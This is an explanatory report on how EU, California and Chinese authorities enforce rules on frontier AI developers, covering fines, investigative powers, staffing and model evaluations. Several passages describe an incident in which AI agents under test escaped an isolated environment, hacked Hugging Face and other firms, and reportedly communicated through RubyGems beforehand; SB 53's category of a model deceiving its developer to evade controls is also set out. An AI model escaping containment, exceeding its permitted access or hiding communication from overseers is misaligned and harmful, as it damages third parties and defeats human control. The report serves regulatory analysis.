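# How the EU AI Office, California and Chinese regulators enforce rules on frontier AI developers: penalties, powers and technical capacity

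## Who enforces frontier AI rules in the EU, California and China

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer questions on almost any subject and, increasingly, operate computers on their own. Until a few years ago, these companies' safety commitments were voluntary. The European Union, California and China now have binding rules. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and its powers to enforce the part on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services date from August 2023.

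### The enforcing bodies

The AI Office enforces the EU's rules on frontier AI developers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 88* page, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce model providers' duties and requires it to entrust this work to the Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Office as having sole authority over this part of the Act. A national regulator that suspects a model provider of breaking the rules can ask the Commission to act but cannot open a case itself.

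National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on top of models. The AI Office supervises a system instead when one company makes both the system and its underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). ChatGPT, an OpenAI product that runs on OpenAI's models, would fall to the Office on both grounds.

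Enforcement is only part of the Office's job. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff in six units, including "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" but also units for innovation policy, robotics, and health and life science. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can prompt it to evaluate a model by sending a reasoned warning, called a qualified alert.

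The Office can first demand documents and information, then evaluate the model directly, then require the provider to make changes, which at the extreme means taking the model off the market. It can also make a company's own promises legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this option to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, in which a company offers to change its conduct and the investigation ends without a formal finding of infringement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office has named "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool and keeps its formal powers for cases that those talks do not resolve.

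California divides enforcement between two existing offices. Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for a penalty under SB 53. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the largest ones also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. According to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Cal OES must review the incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 gives it no power to fine developers or order them to do anything. The attorney general has broader powers because his office also enforces general law, above all the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

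In China, several government bodies share enforcement, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC regulates online services and generative AI, and it issued the Interim Measures jointly with six other bodies. The most relevant of the six are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which licenses telecoms and internet companies, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, including the officers who handle cybersecurity cases. Bodies that cannot impose penalties do most of the technical work. They include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research and testing institute under MIIT, and TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes the security tests for generative AI.

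### Which developers the rules cover

A company takes on duties under the EU AI Act when it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). The Commission can also designate a model that used less. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

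SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release, but SB 53 itself sets no civil penalty if they don't.

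A practical weakness of both thresholds is that training compute is a number in the developer's own records. The California legislature seems to have recognized this, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify the definitions when it recommends updates to them each year.

The Chinese measures have no compute or revenue threshold. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, and do not cover a company that develops a model and uses it only in-house. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register, and in practice these include ordinary chatbots.

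### What a developer can breach

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with lighter duties for most open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anyone can check whether a training summary exists, but it is harder to judge whether a company has done enough about loss of control, because the regulator may never have handled the model. The Act eases this problem by making obstruction itself punishable. According to the Future of Life Institute, three of the four grounds for a fine concern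 a provider's dealings with the Commission: giving bad answers to a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, but it sets no technical safety standard. The plan must cover how the developer measures dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it responds to incidents. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own plan, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or fails to publish or send a required document. A company with a vague plan therefore has less to breach. The duty to report incidents is firmer but narrow. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or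 serious injury. Such an incident must involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that costs a few million dollars and injures nobody would count only if it involved such deception.

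A Chinese provider must pass a security assessment and register its service before launch, and it must then control what the service produces. The Interim Measures forbid, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power or promotes ethnic hatred. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A breach is either a prohibited output or a missing registration, and an official with an ordinary user account can find both. This evidence is much easier to gather than evidence about a company's internal risk management.

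### Three distinctions

Fines in the EU and China are administrative acts, set by the same authority that investigates the company and decides whether it broke the law. For model providers in the EU, they can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026 and available as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, let the company see the file and respond to preliminary findings. To contest a fine, the company must go to the EU's Court of Justice. In California, by contrast, the attorney general must file a civil suit and prove the violation before collecting any penalty, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation.

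The regimes also differ in timing. Chinese regulators check a public service before release and can refuse it. The EU and California let companies release models without permission and investigate afterwards if something looks wrong. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of release, but no official has to approve it. A check before release doesn't depend on anyone discovering a violation, but it is only as good as its tests and can miss what a model does later or inside the company. A later investigation can focus on a specific event, but only if the investigators hear about it.

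That condition is why the penalty ceiling, the highest fine the law allows, is a poor guide to deterrence. The usual economic treatment of law enforcement looks at the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proof × fine actually imposed

A €100 million fine that a company has a one in a hundred chance of paying has about the same expected cost as a certain fine of €1 million. This calculation leaves out damage to reputation and loss of market access, which companies also care about. A legislature can raise the fine by amending a statute, but the chance that a company is caught and fined depends on staff, access to models and people who come forward. At present it also depends heavily on the developers, who write the incident reports and keep the logs. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and California's SB 53 protects employees who report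 dangers to the attorney general. Both measures make detection more likely without changing the maximum fine.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models reached the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, as City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reports. OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). According to California's later complaint, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents, meaning instances of the models acting on their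 own, took part over some two and a half days. No court has tested those figures. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during security tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the AI agent hacks before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether a formal step would follow. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German outlet Heise, reports that the hacks prompted the requests. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance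 and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

One of the two models was not on any market, and the AI Act applies to models on the Union market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not reach models under test. A Commission official, whose words appear in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, drew the line elsewhere: the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This broad reading could set off the first legal fights between the Commission and the companies, as Punto Informatico notes. The powers that each body has on paper, as of November 2026,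 are these:

| Body | Legal role | Power to fine | Power to test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Supervises providers of general-purpose models for the Commission | Yes, by Commission decision | Yes, including through outside experts |
| Attorney general (California) | Enforces SB 53 and general business law | No; must win a penalty in court | None under SB 53; can subpoena information |
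| Cal OES (California) | Receives and reviews incident reports | No | None under SB 53 |
| CAC (China) | Leads regulation of generative AI and runs registration | Yes | Yes, before launch and in later inspections |
| MIIT and Ministry of Public Security (China) | Enforce within their own fields | Yes | Yes, in inspections; MIIT also has CAICT |
| CAICT (China) | Research and testing institute under MIIT | No | Carries out tests, without power to compel |
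| TC260 (China) | Writes the security standards | No | No; sets the tests that others use |

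## The EU AI Office's first information requests and the fines behind them

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the Act. This date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is well placed to know it because his firm represents such providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*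 (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers use cybersecurity and physical protection of infrastructure to keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The questions came with guidance on how an external evaluation should work because, as Virkkunen says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the most advanced models have become harder to assess.

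The other requests concerned copyright and training data. Many providers had published only a cursory version of the training summary the Act requires, or none. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

Euractiv and Mondaq both report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. But according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave that figure as the total for copyright and safety together. Virkkunen's later figures of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright fit his total. If her figures are right, roughly two thirds of the first letters dealt with a duty whose breach anyone can see from a company's website. The security letters asked for information that the Commission could not see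 for itself.

### What followed the letters

The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports, as well as Chinese firms. The Office had presented its formal powers as a fallback if compliance talks fell short, and in August Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests even though they had been in close contact with Brussels since July. The Office wrote to them after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

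Euronews connects these two requests to the summer's hacking incidents, but the topics Virkkunen listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring) are more general. The AI Office may well have used the letters to ask about the practices that the incidents had called into question, while the companies reported on the incidents themselves through the talks that had begun in July.

In September it came to light that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for sharing software written in Ruby. The models reportedly used the platform to communicate before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to etailment. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file an incident report that the AI Act required. Such reports are the Commission's main source of knowledge about events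 inside a laboratory. The Commission also had no power to fine anyone in May, although providers' duties had applied since August 2025.

A Commission spokesman said that month that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. On 6 October Regnier told AFP that the rules had already made providers hand over information, but he gave no details (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Five days later the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and the requests did not in themselves establish any violation (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Some press reports already described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the procedure that can end in a fine legally starts only when the Commission formally opens proceedings, and none of the reporting up to mid-October describes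 that step. On 2 December Mätzler was still drawing lessons for providers from the August letters.

### From a request to an order

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A request can follow a complaint. Article 89 lets companies that build products on a model complain about its provider, and Mondaq expects these complaints to become an important source of cases. These companies can see more than the public can, such as whether the provider gave them the technical information it owes them.

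If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The original Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and leaves the practical arrangements to a later regulation.

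That regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect two weeks before the letters went out. It sets procedures for model evaluations and proceedings for fines, and adds no new safety duties. To evaluate a model, the Commission must adopt a decision specifying the means, conditions and deadline for access. Access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), to the servers that run it, and to changing the system's state while evaluators interact with it. It can include every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't use its logs to work out what they suspect and prepare its answers or the model accordingly.

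Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its general duties, such as documentation and the copyright policy. It can also order measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. These measures therefore depend heavily on the Office's technical work, because an inconclusive evaluation leaves the Commission without a basis for ordering them. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the Commission has closed a case by making a provider's commitments binding, the implementing regulation lets it reopen the case if the provider breaks them or if the Commission closed the case on incomplete information.

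Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only prima facie evidence of an infringement, meaning evidence that points to one at first sight. The Commission wrote this power into an implementing regulation adopted under provisions of the Act about detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A company that lost a product launch to such an order would probably argue in court that those provisions do not authorize such a power.

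### The fine

Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The 7 percent ceiling mentioned in some press accounts, including one in The Indian Express in July, applies to the AI practices the Act prohibits, not to the duties of model providers.

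The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and on at least one of four grounds. They differ a good deal in how hard they are to prove:

| Ground in Article 101 | What the Commission has to show |
|---|---|
| Infringing the Act's provisions for model providers | For a missing training summary, that it is missing; for weak risk management, that the measures fell short of the Act's requirements |
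| Failing to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | For silence, that the deadline passed; for a misleading answer, the facts that the company left out or misstated |
| Failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 | That the company did not carry out the order |
| Failing to give access to the model for an evaluation under Article 92 | That access did not come, or that it came with restrictions that impeded the work |

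A regulator with little technical capacity could prove most of the breaches in the right-hand column. The exceptions are weak risk management and misleading answers, which are the breaches that matter most for a dangerous model. The Commission could easily prove a case against a company that refuses to cooperate, but would find it hard to prove one against a company that cooperates and leaves something out.

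Unusually, all four grounds for fines under Article 101 carry the same maximum. For AI systems, according to Mondaq, giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, well below the maximum for breaking the main duties. If the same gap existed for models, a provider with something serious to hide could refuse to hand over the evidence and accept the smaller penalty. Article 101 removes that incentive, at least on paper, by setting the same maximum for both violations.

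The Commission sets a fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. It must also take into account any binding commitments the company has made, and any it made in a code of practice. Signatories of the July 2025 code for general-purpose models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Meta. Article 101 does not specify how much signing reduces a fine. A fine for answering an information request a few weeks late would surely be far below the maximum, but the Commission has not yet announced a fine on a model provider, so there is no precedent for estimating the amount.

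### "Simple" requests and the Omnibus

According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". The phrase has a fairly definite meaning in EU procedure, which distinguishes simple requests from requests made by decision, and the AI Act now uses the same distinction for AI systems. A company is free to ignore a simple request, but risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Office issues the request by decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. A provider that knew these rules would conclude from the title that it did not have to answer.

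Mondaq nevertheless calls the requests binding, and Euractiv reports that the companies have a legal duty to supply what the Commission formally asks for. This is consistent with the Commission calling a request simple. The letters concerned the companies' duties as model providers, so Article 91 applies, and it provides for only one kind of request. Under Article 101, failure to comply with that request is a ground for a fine, with no exception for requests the Commission calls simple. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request "is finable on its own".

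The request's title probably does tell a recipient something about what will happen next. According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer receives a second request and then faces a fine. Article 91 does not require the second request. But if the Commission fined a company straight after a "simple" request, the company could argue that the title had misled it, and that it was therefore neither intentional nor negligent in not replying. A provider that does not answer can therefore probably expect one more chance. After that it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, and the Commission would hardly need to investigate to prove the case. Failing to answer also helps the Office justify an evaluation, since insufficient information is one of the conditions for it. A false or incomplete answer is riskier in one respect, because the Commission does not have to send a second request before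 imposing a penalty.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July, mainly to simplify it. The amended Article 75 sets out the Office's exclusive competence over some AI systems, including ChatGPT. A new Article 75a lets the Office inspect a provider's premises and, during the inspection, interview any person subject to the investigation. These powers go further than any in the chapter on models, where Articles 91 to 93 contain no right to enter a building.

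The difference could matter for a company like OpenAI. An inspection of ChatGPT as a system might turn up internal messages or test records that the company would not have volunteered in reply to a written request. But the inspection would have to concern the system, and a company would object if the Office used it to search for evidence about a model. It isn't clear that an internal test of agents that no customer uses would involve a system on the market for the Office to inspect.

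### The provider's defence

Under Article 94, providers have the procedural rights of EU product law before the Commission requests a measure under Article 93. These include being told the reasons and normally having at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider preliminary findings and, under the implementing regulation, allows at least 21 days for a written reply. It may disregard anything that arrives late.

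The provider can see the file only after it has received those findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider must name in advance, can normally read the file without redactions as long as they do not share its contents with their client. Neither they nor the provider can see internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel. In a case about model safety, the company's own researchers might understand the evidence best but be unable to see all of it.

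The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or five years from when the conduct ends if it is continuing. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a request for information, a request for access, an invitation to structured talks or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court does not count. The August letters therefore restarted the period for whatever conduct they concerned. The Commission can take years over a detailed technical case with little risk of losing its power to fine, but the fine deters less if a company expects to pay it in 2032 for a decision its managers make in 2026.

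If a provider challenges the fine, the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase it. It is harder to predict whether the judges would second-guess a disputed technical finding about a model, because no such case exists yet.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The largest legal uncertainty is whether the Act covers the incidents that put pressure on the Commission to act. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was not on any market, and in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

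The case against the Commission begins with the text of the Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development, and he says the drafters never envisaged such escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in Soares' article that the Act is product legislation and that its central concepts presuppose that a company has put a product on offer.

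The Commission's statements don't quite match. It told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until retirement. Regnier said that the law is enforceable from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. The anonymous Commission official who ruled out enforcement during testing made the same exception. These statements can be reconciled if the duties begin with training but the Commission uses its powers over the early stages only when the effects reach Europe. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident also affected customers in the EU.

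The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The comparison is a persuasive reason for wanting jurisdiction, since the people harmed do not care whether the company had launched the product, but it gives less support to the legal argument. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A breakout that the company neither planned nor noticed at first does not fit that definition well.

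Scannell has the better argument, based on the text of the Act, about an unreleased model that does harm during a test, but his argument is narrower than it may seem. OpenAI is a provider because it already sells models in Europe, and it has duties for those models whatever happens in its tests. The claim that the Act did not yet apply is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face incident, because it was not the unreleased one. The Commission can also ask a provider how it secures its released models, and a misleading answer would be a breach regardless of where the incident happened. In the RubyGems case, the Commission has already treated a report about an escape from testing as compulsory. If it fined OpenAI for omitting that report, the courts would have to decide whether the Act applied.

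Even if the Commission won, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model would have no effect on one that nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Soares' article that a provider can also say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and moved to another. He would prefer the Commission to check whether companies keep their promises under the code of practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. He would also like it to clarify which precautions it could demand, such as restricting internet access until a developer has addressed the safety problems. That order would address the cause of the summer's incidents, but if Scannell is right, the Commission could hardly impose it on an internal test.

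Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. They note that the EU shelved separate AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers accountable for harm. The Commission rejects the claim. Existing product liability law might help a victim, but Gori notes that a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that the product left its control against its will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that the developer did not want the escape, or whether the developer must show what it did to prevent one.

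### Pressure to fine, and pressure not to

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to ask them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on penalties in appropriate cases (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She also wanted the Office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models, and to look at biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a major incident.

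The August requests partly met that appeal, since the Office acted early and included the most advanced developers. But it also spread its first effort over about 20 companies whose training-data summaries were missing or inadequate. That choice is easy to defend because rights holders need the summaries and the cases are simple to prove, but the summaries don't show whether a model can break out of a test environment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests "a necessary first step" and said that they were not enough to enforce the Act.

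The Commission also faces pressure from Washington not to impose large fines. In July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition-style law for the largest online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, said it would pay "a very big price" and threatened substantial tariffs. Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so a large fine under Article 101 would probably provoke the same reaction. An anonymous EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against US firms because Europe depends on their technology.

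American policy can also obstruct enforcement earlier, during evidence gathering. AFP reports that US export control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and the same official conceded that this could happen again. Article 101 penalises providers that intentionally or negligently withhold access. If a company withheld access because its own government forbade the transfer, the Commission might find that defence hard to answer, and the Office would still not have tested the model.

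Despite these threats, the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic a few weeks after the Google fine. A request for information carries little political risk, since it involves no accusation and the Commission need not name the recipients. Binding commitments also carry little risk, because the Commission could use them to get a developer to change its testing practices without announcing a fine on an American company. If Washington keeps up the pressure, the first serious case is more likely to end in binding commitments than in a penalty close to 3 percent.

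## The AI Office's evaluators and its scientific panel

The AI Office's "AI Safety" unit, known inside the Commission as A3, does most of the technical work behind these powers. It checks how developers assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. If the Commission ever has to prove that a company's risk management was inadequate, the unit's staff will have to find the evidence.

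### Staff on the day enforcement began

The unit's reported size ranges from about 35 people to just over 40. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 a few days before the powers took effect. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian summary of Politico's reporting, gave 37. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article from August, an AI researcher estimated that the unit had about 35 people, and a Commission official put the whole Office at about 145.

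The Commission's own figure is a little higher. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen replied that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The New York Times put the number at about 40 in late September, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

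The Office as a whole is older and larger, but it has grown more slowly than the Commission intended. Euronews (2024) reported an initial plan for about 100 staff, 20 of them transferred from within the Commission, and a few months later Eunews (2024) reported a plan for 140. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of that year. The Office had still not reached the resulting total of about 160 in August 2026.

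| Date | Source of the figure | Whole Office | Safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (plan) | Commission minutes, in Euronews | about 100 | – |
| May 2024 (plan) | Eunews | 140 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | Transformer | more than 125 | – |
| 2026, before August | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández | more than 140 | more than 40 |
| 28 July 2026 | Stan | – | 36 |
| 1 August 2026 | Politico, in tportal | – | 37 |
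| August 2026 | Commission official and a researcher, in Dagens PS | about 145 | about 35 |
| 27 September 2026 | New York Times, in Uuk | – | about 40 |

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. This figure probably refers to posts that the Commission had yet to fill, because the other staff counts would be far too low if 38 new people had already arrived. Politis's *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two enforcement units have 71 people together and that about 40 more contract posts are expected in 2027. Forkast gives 8 September 2026 as the closing date for applications to about 40 such posts.

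Many of the new recruits will probably not work on frontier models. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 additional staff to centralise enforcement of the Act and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under supervision. Both tasks come from the Digital Omnibus and, as Christoph argues, worsen the staff shortage.

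### Pay, hiring and money

Transformer reported that the Office's job postings offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. That is good pay for a researcher in most of Europe, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is an unwritten preference for a balance among the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs.

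The unit has nonetheless attracted people who know the field. Its first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Keeping such people is harder. Wout Schellaert, who had evaluated models for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. At least two members of the Office moved to AISI in 2025. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain says in tportal's article that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

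Two senior posts stayed empty for long periods. From mid-2024 to the end of 2025 the safety unit had no permanent head, and Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran it herself. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked in telecoms policy and research funding but had no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant the following autumn. Verdict reports that by August 2026 the post had gone to Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. The unit prepared the code of practice for general-purpose models during this period, so it could work without them. But Delescluse had about seven months to prepare for enforcement, and Abate probably had less.

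The Office's funding has been tight from the start. The Commission said in early 2024 that it had not counted on additional financing for the Office in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. The Center for Future Generations, a think tank, puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, while AISI started with £100 million. Unlike AISI, the Office has a law to enforce, and its funding must also cover work on innovation and robotics, so it has less for testing models than this comparison suggests.

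### How an evaluation would run

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to do so on its behalf. Contractors also help by supplying tests, infrastructure and specialist labour, but the Office's officials remain responsible for the case.

The Commission described the contractors' work in its tender notice *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks such as damage to democratic processes. The work in each lot follows roughly the same order:

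1. Contractors and officials hold workshops to model the risk. They write down scenarios in which a model contributes to serious harm, and set thresholds for how capable a model must be before a scenario becomes a concern.
2. The contractors build new tests that only the Commission holds, and fit existing public tests into the same framework.
3. They write a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing a model with those tests.
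4. For difficult cases, they carry out red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it.

The contractors also brief the Office on new models, incidents and techniques. The sixth lot covers the software and cloud infrastructure for testing agents, because these tests need an environment for the agents to act in as well as a list of questions.

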